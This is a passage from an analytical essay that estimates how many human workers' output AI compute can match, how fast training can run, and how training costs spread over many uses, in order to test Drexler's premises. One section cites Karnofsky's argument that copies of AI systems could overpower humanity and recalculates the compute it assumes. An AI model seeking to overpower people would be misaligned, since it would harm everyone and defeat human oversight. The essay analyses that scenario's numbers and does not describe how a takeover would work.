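| Utilisation and cost per token | Tokens per second | People, by thinking speed | People, by METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 600 billion FLOP | 83 | 10 | 0.3 to 3 |
| 10%, 300 billion FLOP | 330 | 40 | 1 to 12 |
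| 30%, 100 billion FLOP | 3,000 | 360 | 11 to 110 |
| 10%, 32 billion FLOP (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 3,100 | 370 | 11 to 110 |

The last column is more reliable than the one before it because it is based on finished work rather than an analogy between tokens and thoughts. Its DeepSeek figures, though, rest on the generous assumption that a smaller model needs no more tokens than GPT-5 did. The machine's output can fall below one person's only in the least favourable row.

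Two rougher estimates land in the same place. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, works from current prices and puts an hour of expert labour at about half an hour on an H100, so that one chip does the work of two people. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, starts from the output of a server with eight H200 chips, about 3,000 tokens per second at best. That is 375 per chip, close to the 330 above. The post then keeps half the capacity in reserve for busy periods and allows each agent 100 tokens per second, which leaves just under two agents per chip. (An agent here is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools as it goes.)

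Milkweed restricts the estimate to tasks that models already solve, as Epoch's researchers did. This selection favours low figures, as it does in Drexler's comparisons, so the estimates don't show how much computing power software would need to do a whole job.

### The calculation with 2026 models

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes it possible to estimate utilisation instead of guessing. It models a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, with a combined peak of 720 PFLOP/s, running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

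The rack first processes all of a request's input tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Then it writes the output one token at a time. At each step of the writing, the chips have to read the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds at the rack's full memory speed. Reading them takes as long for one user as for several hundred, so operators serve many users together. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, adding users raises the rack's total output up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and extra users slow everyone down without raising total output.

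The calculation also includes speculative decoding, in which a small program guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. In theory, the rack should then produce more than 600,000 tokens per second. When the researchers fitted their calculation to 111 test runs on real hardware, they found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second, or 560 per PFLOP/s. Measured by thinking speed, that equals 66 people. Measured by METR's tasks, it equals the work of 2 to 20 people, if Kimi needs about as many tokens as GPT-5.

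Output falls 40-fold when requests have longer inputs of 128,000 tokens, one of the settings the researchers use to represent agents. A PFLOP/s would then yield only about 14 tokens per second, or between a twentieth and a half of one person's work, judging by METR's tasks.

That figure is too pessimistic for an agent that spends hours on one job. It is based on the model processing the whole input for each request, but according to 01.me, an agent's machine can store results from earlier steps and reuse them, so keeping old material in the input takes almost no extra computing. A newer benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, covers this case by replaying real coding sessions, including tool calls, and keeping every simulated agent busy throughout. It measures the tradeoff between total output and the speed each agent gets. According to NVIDIA, a system has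 to meet set targets for how soon each agent's output starts and how fast it comes.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an H200 chip served 1.4 agents at once and the newer GB300 served 57.5. The H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, roughly 1 PFLOP/s, so it served roughly 1.4 agents per PFLOP/s. The GB300's figure depends on which peak speed one uses. It is about 4 agents per PFLOP/s using the chip's peak of 15 PFLOP/s for operations on 4-bit numbers, and about 26 using the 2.25 PFLOP/s that Beam's developers quoted for essentially the same chip in training.

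The 41-fold gain from one chip to the other far exceeds the increase in arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. On that broader measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A PFLOP/s of new hardware can therefore run more agents than a PFLOP/s of old hardware, so any fixed conversion from FLOP/s to workers goes out of date.

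The figures per PFLOP/s describe a share of a large, busy machine rather than a standalone 1 PFLOP/s machine. A 1 PFLOP/s machine built in the same proportions as the GB200 rack would have about 19 gigabytes of fast memory, too little to load Kimi K2.6. The smallest machine that could load it would need three of the rack's chips, which together provide about 30 PFLOP/s, and it would reach its full output only if it had many tasks to run at once.

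Kimi and DeepSeek are also not the most capable models, and the best ones appear to need much more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips the industry can make from memory shipped between 2025 and 2027 could run about 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a corresponding figure of 33 to 171 million for top models. These figures imply that a top-model agent needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent. If a GB300 can run 26 DeepSeek agents per PFLOP/s, it can run only about 0.4 to 2.3 top-model agents per PFLOP/s.

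That is close to one agent per PFLOP/s, though an agent isn't the same as a worker. Li and Bye count only hours. Because the top-model agents would run through nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, but they may get more done per hour than a person does, or do it worse. The hardware gap may also be somewhat overstated, because the estimate for top models uses the cost of an hour of agent time, which can include the developer's profit.

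### When ability comes from more thinking

The number of tokens per task is partly the developers' choice, although the calculations so far treat it as a property of the task. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, call more tools, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. The first human-level software might therefore reach that level only by using an enormous amount of computing for inference. In that case, it would be slow or scarce, and there would be no hardware overhang.

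Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI risk, has made a related argument, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). He argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by getting them to think for longer, and that developers pay for training once but someone has to pay for the extra thinking every time a model is used.

GPT-5 used very roughly 300,000 tokens for an hour's worth of work on METR's tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the first software that can do an expert's entire job needs a hundred times as many, or 30 million tokens per hour of the expert's work. A 1 PFLOP/s machine generating 330 tokens per second would take 25 hours to do what the expert does in one. With the 19 trillion tokens a day of the October 2025 estimate, OpenAI could run about 80,000 such workers instead of 7 million, enough for a large research staff but too few for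 a new labour force.

This software could be slow or merely scarce, depending on how it uses the tokens. Extra machines do little to shorten one long chain of reasoning, but they can run a hundred separate attempts at once, which gives a quick answer to a customer who can pay a high price.

Chess went through a stage like this. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it ran on a supercomputer with purpose-built chips. Programs on ordinary PCs were clearly weaker at normal playing speed. Given far more time per move, a PC could have searched as many positions as Deep Blue did, if its small memory had allowed it. In that sense, affordable computers of the day played at champion level but slower than a champion. This comparison fits Drexler's claim, which concerns how long a machine takes to produce work of a given quality, even though a champion with weeks to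 think about each move would also play better.

The claim that machines do a task far faster than people whenever they learn to do it is partly true, but much of the pattern comes from how we award credit. We tend to say that a machine has learned a task only once it can do it in a practical amount of time. A program that needed a million years per move to play Go superbly would not be credited with mastering the game.

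On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software through mouse clicks and menus, the best agent in March 2026 succeeded on 72.7% of tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. But according to a post on 01.me, agents on such tasks take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and late steps can take three times as long as early ones, so even successful agents are often much slower than people. Agents have also reached human-level competence in work on code and documents, but there they are much faster than people, with 10 to 100 times a person's productivity according to the same post.

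### How quickly the need for computing falls

The usual reply is that expensive abilities become cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold. That is about 80-fold per year, so this example is unusually favourable.

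These costs are in dollars, so they fall partly because computing gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing fell about a sixth as fast in compound terms, or around 1.5-fold per year. The remaining decline, roughly eightfold per year, must have other causes. Better algorithms and training let smaller models reach the same score, operators have learned to serve models with less waste, and some sellers may have cut their margins. Of these, only lower margins would leave the amount of computing unchanged.

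Other estimates are lower. According to gu-log, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, answered Ord with a figure of 5- to 10-fold per year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by a little over half per year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens, which outweighed the drop in price per token.

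At the slowest of these rates, the imaginary expert system would remain slower than the human expert for years. The table starts with a machine that takes 25 hours to do what the expert does in one, and shows how long it would take for a machine *of the same price* to match the expert's speed.

| Yearly fall in cost | Until human pace | Until ten times human pace |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | 15 months | 26 months |
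| 5- to 10-fold (Denain) | 17 to 24 months | 2.4 to 3.4 years |
| About 2-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 4.4 years | 7.6 years |

If cost per task didn't fall at all, the machine would never catch up. But Zhu tracks cost per task as buyers keep moving to models that do more reasoning, presumably because they want better answers. The question here is how the cost of an ability changes once somebody has achieved it, so it makes more sense to hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest way to reach it, as Emberson and Roodman do.

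Their rate has its own weakness, because it tracks the price of reaching a benchmark score rather than the price of doing a job. A small model can learn to pass a science exam without becoming as useful as the large model it matches, and some models have probably seen the questions in training. When Zhu left out benchmarks that showed signs of this contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly fall in price changed by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the fall itself. The cost of doing an expert's whole job could easily fall more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions. On the other hand, software that can do an expert's job could also work on making itself cheaper to run.

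Demand may keep human-level software scarce for a while even if the computing it needs falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a fixed model grows 3.4-fold per year, while demand for tokens grows about 10-fold. Software engineers already use tokens in large quantities. Some at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on them, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By the METR conversion, that many tokens equals between half a day and six days of an engineer's work.

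How much computing human-level software needs depends on when one asks. When it first arrives, it could need almost any amount, because a laboratory that wants to be first will pay for as much as it takes to get there. Drexler's claim of a hardware overhang concerns this first arrival, and it is the weaker part of his case. The evidence from narrow programs doesn't support it, and the best models of 2026 seem to need around 1 PFLOP/s per agent even for work that falls short of human level in places.

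Human-level software should eventually need much less computing. If costs keep falling 13-fold per year, within 11 to 19 months an agent as good as today's best will cost no more than DeepSeek V4 Pro does now. Forecasts of very large and very fast AI workforces assume progress of this kind. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing to run a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, but only after large gains in algorithmic efficiency and mostly on specialised chips. Drexler set no deadline, and his conclusion, if taken as a claim about total output, requires only a few years of such improvement after the first expensive system succeeds.

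## Whether training is fast by human standards

Premise 3 is that training can be fast in wall-clock time. Drexler bases it on the same narrow programs he used to compare machines with brains. He estimates that training takes about 10 exaFLOP (1 exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP) for an image or speech system and about 1,000 exaFLOP for Google's translation system. A 1 PFLOP/s machine running at peak speed would finish the smaller job in just under 3 hours and the larger one in 12 days. People take months or years to learn to recognise objects, follow speech or translate.

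At the 21% utilisation that Beam's developers reached, the training times rise to only 13 hours and 55 days, so training these programs is still fast by human standards.

But each of them learned one skill in one training run. Training time can also mean the time it takes to develop a model, from the first experiments to release, or the time a finished system needs to learn a task it has never done. These three durations have moved in different directions since 2019.

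### The same sum for a general model

In December 2026, Anthropic published part of its training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), with figures going back to its early models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure covers every stage of training and that many of the models used considerably less. A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

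So 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable round number for a training run near the top of the range. A single 1 PFLOP/s machine running at peak speed would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. At 40% utilisation, one machine would need 7,900 years and 100,000 machines would need 29 days. A run a tenth of the size would still take one machine more than 300 years at peak speed.

Training a smaller model on a single 1 PFLOP/s machine would also be slow by human standards. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a modest general-purpose language model whose main training stage used about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This took 23 days on up to 512 older NVIDIA chips running at 21% of peak performance. At the same utilisation, one 1 PFLOP/s machine would have taken more than eight years, which is no faster than a child's schooling.

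If a professional needs 25 years from birth to become competent, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take just as long on about 320 of Drexler's machines at 40% utilisation, or about 140 of today's B300 chips. That is far less hardware than the clusters developers use, but more than a small firm would buy to run a model. The comparison slightly understates what the machines accomplish, because a general model covers many more subjects than any one professional does.

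Premise 3 is therefore true of today's general models only when they are trained on hardware that isn't affordable in Drexler's sense. He allowed for this, noting that developers can train with more than 1 PFLOP/s, but the argument then depends heavily on premise 4, that many users can share the cost.

Drexler also suggested that developers could avoid large training runs. Broad abilities can often be built by coordinating narrower ones, so developers could train many small systems separately, with little communication between them. 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train 100,000 systems the size of his translation example, each needing 12 days on one machine. Leading developers have mostly trained one large general model first and specialised it afterwards. His suggestion could still prove workable, but the systems that now do broad work provide little evidence for it.

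Matching a past training result should get easier over time. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold per year, and that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. Together these give a roughly fourfold gain per year. If both trends held, a machine bought for the same price about four years from now could match the result of today's 10^26 FLOP run within 25 years, and one bought about six and a half years from now could do so within a year. By then the leading models would presumably be much larger.

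### How many machines can share a run

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's errors. These results together are called the gradient. The software then adjusts every parameter a little, and the next step starts from the new values, so the steps have to run in order. Within a step, however, a thousand machines can each process a thousandth of the batch and average their results.

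Using more machines in this way saves time only if a bigger batch means fewer steps. A gradient calculated from one batch is an estimate, like an opinion poll. Asking 1,000 voters instead of 10 makes a poll far more accurate, but asking 100,000 instead of 1,000 would rarely change what a campaign decides.

Drexler relied on a 2018 paper about this limit, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. They proposed a quantity called the gradient noise scale, whose simplest form is

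noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and |G|² is its squared length. The term tr(Σ) is the variance between the gradients of single examples, added up over all parameters. If examples pull in very different directions compared with their average, the noise scale is large and so is the batch worth using. The noise scale roughly predicts the critical batch size, B_crit, beyond which extra machines bring sharply diminishing returns. For a batch of size B,

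steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

data processed = minimum data × (1 + B / B_crit)

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Data processed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size takes ten times as many machines and cuts the number of training steps more than fivefold. Another tenfold increase in batch size and machines cuts the new number of steps by only 45% and multiplies the total computing by 5.5.

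McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale was larger for harder tasks. Drexler took this as a sign that training times "could remain moderate" as systems became more capable, because training on harder tasks could use more machines in parallel.

Later research partly supports Drexler. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters for *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and much less on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies their result as a formula, with a critical batch size of about 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. The formula gives about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion.

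The data grew 152-fold between those two runs, but the critical batch size grew only about elevenfold, so the number of steps at that batch size rises from about 2,600 to 37,000. Bigger jobs do allow more parallel machines, as Drexler hoped, but the work grows faster than the number of machines that can efficiently share it. To keep the run equally short, each step has to take less time.

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 500 billion active parameters trained with 10^26 FLOP would process 33 trillion tokens. The formula then gives a critical batch size of about 52 million tokens, or roughly 640,000 steps, although this extrapolates far beyond the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested. In the 29-day run on 100,000 machines, each step would take about four seconds.

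An even split of the batch gives each machine only 520 tokens. The model's parameters alone would fill a terabyte at two bytes each, which is too much for one machine's fast memory. Developers therefore have to split the model as well as the batch. They might put different layers on different machines, or divide the arithmetic of a single layer among several machines.

Splitting the model means that machines have to exchange intermediate results many times within each step. At the end of the step, all the copies of the model have to combine their gradients, which in this example amount to about another terabyte. Doubling the number of machines halves the arithmetic each one does, but the messages don't shrink in proportion, and every message takes some minimum time to arrive. Past some point, the chips would spend most of each step waiting for data.

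### Training on long tasks

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text that people have already written. Machines can therefore process any part of the text at any time. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training. In this stage, a model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to good results.

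The model has to write an attempt one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, while it can process the tokens of a stored page in parallel. If the attempt uses other software, the model also has to wait for that software to respond. A thousand machines can make a thousand attempts at once, but an update based on all of them has to wait for the slowest attempt to finish.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model released after a reinforcement learning run of 40 steps. In a run of that length, waiting for attempts to finish would take at least 40 minutes if each attempt took one minute, 13 days if each took eight hours, and nine months if each took a week, however many machines the developer owned. Developers can shorten the wait by updating the model while slow attempts are still running, but the model then learns partly from attempts made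 by an out-of-date version. They can also reward progress partway through a task, if they can measure it.

This stage greatly affects what models can do. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured prediction on different data, and the index scores came from differing test setups. If developers want systems that can handle jobs lasting weeks, and have to train them on jobs that long, time could limit training more than the supply of chips does.

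### How long runs last

Large training runs have grown longer. Meta's Llama 3, a leading model of 2024, took up to about 90 days to train. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training time has grown about 1.4-fold per year, based on 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. Extrapolating that trend from 90 days in mid-2024 would give about seven months by the end of 2026, but developers rarely publish how long their newest runs take.

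There is an economic reason to expect training runs to stop getting longer. A developer who starts early gets more training days, but commits to older chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that runs longer than 14 to 15 months would be outperformed by runs that started later. Epoch AI's newer estimate of this limit is 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2.

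The newer figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model has to be finished by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a steady exponential rate g. A run of length L then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run starts with older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. Multiplying the threefold and 1.35-fold yearly rates above gives a 4.05-fold yearly improvement, so g = ln 4.05, or about 1.4 per year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

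Faster progress shortens the best training run. If algorithms improved sixfold per year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit would drop below six months. The calculation is simplified, since developers can add new chips partway through a run, but it is a sound reason to expect single runs to stay much shorter than a human education while the technology keeps improving quickly. Developers who want more training than fits in that time have to use more machines, as they already do. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters as the likely main source of growth in training computing since 2018.

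### From the first experiment to a release

The final training run is only part of developing a model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* lists about 53,000 chip-hours for the stages that led to the released version. That figure excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, side experiments and the computing used to translate training text. People also have to collect the data, design the experiments and decide what to try next.

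Later stages of training can take a long time even when they need little computing. In *EngGPT2*, an intermediate stage used only about 5% of the total chip-hours but lasted seven days, almost a third as long as the main stage, because the developers ran it on 64 chips instead of 512.

Model releases have come very close together. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, counted four frontier models released in a single week around the start of September 2026. One of them was Gemini 3.8, Google's second new version in less than a month.

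A frontier model can take longer to develop than the time between releases. Companies work on several models at once, so a new one can come out every month even if each takes a year. A new version can also be an existing model with further training, as the nearly identical pretraining results of the three Sonnet models suggest.

A model can also remain unreleased for months after its training run ends. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, identifies three internal models dated August, September and November 2026. None was public by early December, so the August model had gone unreleased for more than three months.

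The evidence doesn't support Drexler's "hours" to "weeks" for the whole development of a model. Months to a year or more seems likelier for a new frontier model, though companies disclose too little to settle it. That is still short compared with the time it takes to raise and educate a person. A fairer comparison might be with retraining an experienced worker, which can take a few months, and developing a new model isn't clearly faster than that. But an employer who wants a machine to do a new task seldom needs a new model.

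### Picking up a new task

A finished model can learn from material in its input without any change to its parameters (in-context learning). For example, if a user pastes in a company's style guide and one corrected letter, the model can correct other letters in the same way.

Training can be very fast on affordable hardware. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion FLOP per token read, so a 1 PFLOP/s machine at 10% utilisation could do the basic arithmetic for reading a manual of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, in 16 seconds. A person reading at 380 words per minute would take more than three hours. The 16-second estimate leaves out the extra computation that long texts require and assumes that the machine has enough memory. Reading a manual isn't the same as mastering the job, for a model or a person, but Drexler's premise now holds by a wide margin for tasks that a written explanation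 and a few examples can convey.

Language models acquired much of their ability to use a single example through training on enormous amounts of text. A system can therefore learn efficiently once it is trained, even though training it was extremely inefficient. Drexler took the ability to learn from single examples as a reason to expect more efficient training too, but that doesn't follow.

Language models train on far more words than people hear growing up. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 130 million by age 18. One training stage in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* covered 974 billion tokens, or about 730 billion words, which is more than 5,000 times as many. The model had already been through pretraining before that stage. People also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so counting words overstates the gap somewhat.

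Machines make up for this by reading quickly. That stage took about 25,000 chip-hours, or just under three years on one H200 chip running at roughly 1 PFLOP/s. A person reading nonstop at 380 words per minute would need about 3,700 years to read the same text. Needing thousands of times more examples is therefore not a great handicap when the examples already exist in digital form, but it is a serious one when they are scarce or slow to produce, as with outcomes of rare operations or results of field trials.

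When in-context learning isn't enough, developers can train an existing model further. The 40-step reinforcement learning run took 763 chip-hours, or 32 days on a single H200 if the job would fit on one. The final stages of training for EngGPT2 took about 4,000 hours on an older chip, which would be about 52 days on a 1 PFLOP/s machine at the same utilisation. Both times are close to Drexler's estimates for translation. But the supervised training on worked examples that came before the 40-step run took about 17,000 chip-hours, or nearly two years on one chip. So adapting a general model can take only weeks on affordable hardware, but it doesn't always.

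People still have a clear advantage in learning on the job. A commercial model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a user's correction affects the rest of that session but, by default, not the next one. Developers get around this by having the system save notes and read them later, which works well for facts and instructions but less well for the kind of judgement a person builds up over months of practice and couldn't easily write down.

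The size of the input is also a constraint. At the thinking speed Epoch AI used to count digital workers, a person processes about 240,000 tokens in a working day. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about half a day's worth, and a million tokens would hold about four days' worth, whereas an employee with a year's experience draws on about 250 days. Most of what happened on those days isn't worth keeping, so good notes could preserve much of the value, but someone or something has to judge which parts will matter later.

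One possible remedy is to update the model's parameters continually. Training on a token takes only about three times as much computing as reading it. But further training on narrow material can damage a model's other abilities, and a single pass over a new document often teaches the model little that it can apply elsewhere. A model that changes every day also needs testing every day, and a provider with many customers has to keep what the model learns from one customer away from the others.

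If developers solve these problems, machines could quite suddenly overtake people at learning on the job, because copies of a system can share what they learn. Elsewhere in his report, Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars that pool their experience. If a thousand copies each worked for one day, they would gather about four working years of experience, and one round of training could pass on the useful part to all of them.

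## Spreading the cost of training over many systems

Premise 4 is that developers can spread the cost of one training run over everything the model later does. In section 40.5 of his report, Drexler argues that training could therefore be very expensive without undercutting the effect of cheap work on affordable machines. The arithmetic is simple:

cost per task = training cost ÷ number of tasks + running cost per task

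Suppose training takes 10^26 FLOP, and a model uses 10^18 FLOP to do what a person does in a working day. (The second figure is rounded, and is close to what Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers implies.) Training then takes as much compute as 100 million working days of use. Spread over a billion working days, it adds 10^17 FLOP to each, or 10%. OpenAI's inference capacity in October 2025, about 10^25 FLOP per day, would be enough to do a billion working days in 100 days.

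Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computing as processing one in use, whatever the model's size. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens must therefore process about 100 trillion in use to match the computing that went into training it. Reinforcement learning makes this rule less exact, because the model also has to generate many long attempts during training.

The formula covers only costs, not times. A system that takes 25 hours to do an expert's one hour of work will still take 25 hours after a billion customers have paid off its training. Premise 4 therefore supports the word "affordable" in Drexler's claim, but not "superhuman speeds".

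### What copying changes

The work of teaching people can also be shared, since one author can write a textbook that millions of students use, but each student still has to study it. Drexler points out that children spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics, because nobody can copy the skill from one head to another. Making another copy of a trained program takes only a software download.

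In section 16.6, he extends the point from training to supervision. If N copies of a system do similar work, the training cost per copy falls as 1/N, and pooling their experience makes them cheaper to supervise as well. Suppose a system needs human advice whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation. The interruptions might be intolerable for one copy, but with a million copies, a person gives the advice once and the developer passes it on to all of them. The same goes for new kinds of error, if the developer corrects them promptly. However, copying spreads faults as easily as skills, so an unnoticed error will be in all million copies.

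In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could overpower humanity even if each were no more capable than a person. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

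Running the copies still costs money. A developer who owns the machines can switch them from training to inference, but one who rents them has to pay for the second year as well as the first. Karnofsky's conclusion needs only the weaker assumption that someone will pay the same amount again, which seems safe if the system can do a person's job.

Karnofsky's figure also depends heavily on the size of the training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to 100 million working days, or about 400,000 working years, which is about 1/800 of his total. If the run took 90 days, the same machines could afterwards do the work of about 1.1 million people at once. If they ran at 10% utilisation, rather than the roughly 25% that training might achieve, the number would be around 440,000, comparable to the staff of a very large company but far smaller than the human workforce.

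Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar claim about the near future in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that developers will be able to use the resources that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies follows from the size of the cluster, but the speed is a separate assumption that multiplies the compute required. A million copies that each did ten days' work in a day would need 10^25 FLOP per day, about as much as OpenAI had for all its inference in October 2025.

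### Paying for the experiments

Premise 4 looks strongest when "training cost" means only the final run that produces a released model. Someone also has to pay for the trial versions, failed ideas and unreleased models that come before it.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two costs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock market filings. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

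Denain and Wu's method also gives a training run's cost in dollars, by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP a chip achieves in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. An H100 has a peak of 0.99 PFLOP/s and rents for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At 25% utilisation, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for most training, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $310 million. A working day of 10^18 FLOP takes 2.8 chip-hours at 10% utilisation and costs about $7.60.

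The table shows how much has to be charged for each working day, on top of that $7.60, to cover the cost of training. The last column assumes that research and training together cost ten times as much as the final run, which was roughly the case at OpenAI.

| Working days of use | Time at OpenAI's October 2025 capacity | Share of the final run | Share of all research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
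| 10 million | 1 day | $31 | $310 |
| 100 million | 10 days | $3.10 | $31 |
| 1 billion | 100 days | $0.31 | $3.10 |
| 10 billion | 2.7 years | $0.03 | $0.31 |

Even with all the experiments included, the cost of training comes to less than $11 a day when spread over a billion working days. Spreading the cost therefore makes training affordable if enough people use the model for long enough.

In practice, companies have spent about as much on developing models as on running them, or more. Epoch AI estimated that inference took about 44% of OpenAI's computing in 2025, leaving more than half for research and training. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split at roughly even.

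Anthropic spends an even larger share of its compute budget on development. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Less than a third of the compute spending went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The total was therefore more than three times the cost of running the models, but revenue still comfortably covered it.

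Growth is part of the explanation. Developers spend on research this year to build models they will sell to more customers next year. Suppose a company uses 56% of its computing for development and 44% for inference, as Epoch AI thought OpenAI did in 2025, and its inference then quadruples. Development adds about 32% to the running cost if spread over the following year's use, compared with 127% if spread over the same year's. So Drexler could still be right about companies whose accounts seem to show the opposite. But if growth stalls, the 127% figure applies.

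### How long a model earns its keep

The number of tasks in the formula is a model's rate of use multiplied by its time in service, which is short. If a model handles a fifth of OpenAI's October 2025 inference for three months before a successor replaces it, it does about 180 million working days of work. Its final training run adds $1.70 to the cost of each day, and all the research behind it adds about $17, more than twice the running cost.

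The real position is usually better than this, because much of the investment is still useful after a model is replaced. The successor may be the same pretrained model with further training, and what a company learned from experiments for one model helps it build the next. The cost of those experiments is therefore hard to assign to any one product.

Competition shortens the working life of a model. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match the abilities of frontier models in less than a year. Anyone can download such a model without helping to fund the research behind it. Denain and Wu add that a company behind the frontier could learn from the leaders which methods work and skip many of the failed experiments. MiniMax may have done this. Its final training runs took a larger share of its spending, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13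 million exchanges from Claude, presumably to train its own models on them. But Z.ai doesn't show the same pattern, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Copying by rivals matters less to Drexler's argument than to investors. Even if a developer never recovers its costs, users can still run the trained model for the price of inference. But developers who foresee such losses might not pay for the next expensive training run, which would undermine his premise.

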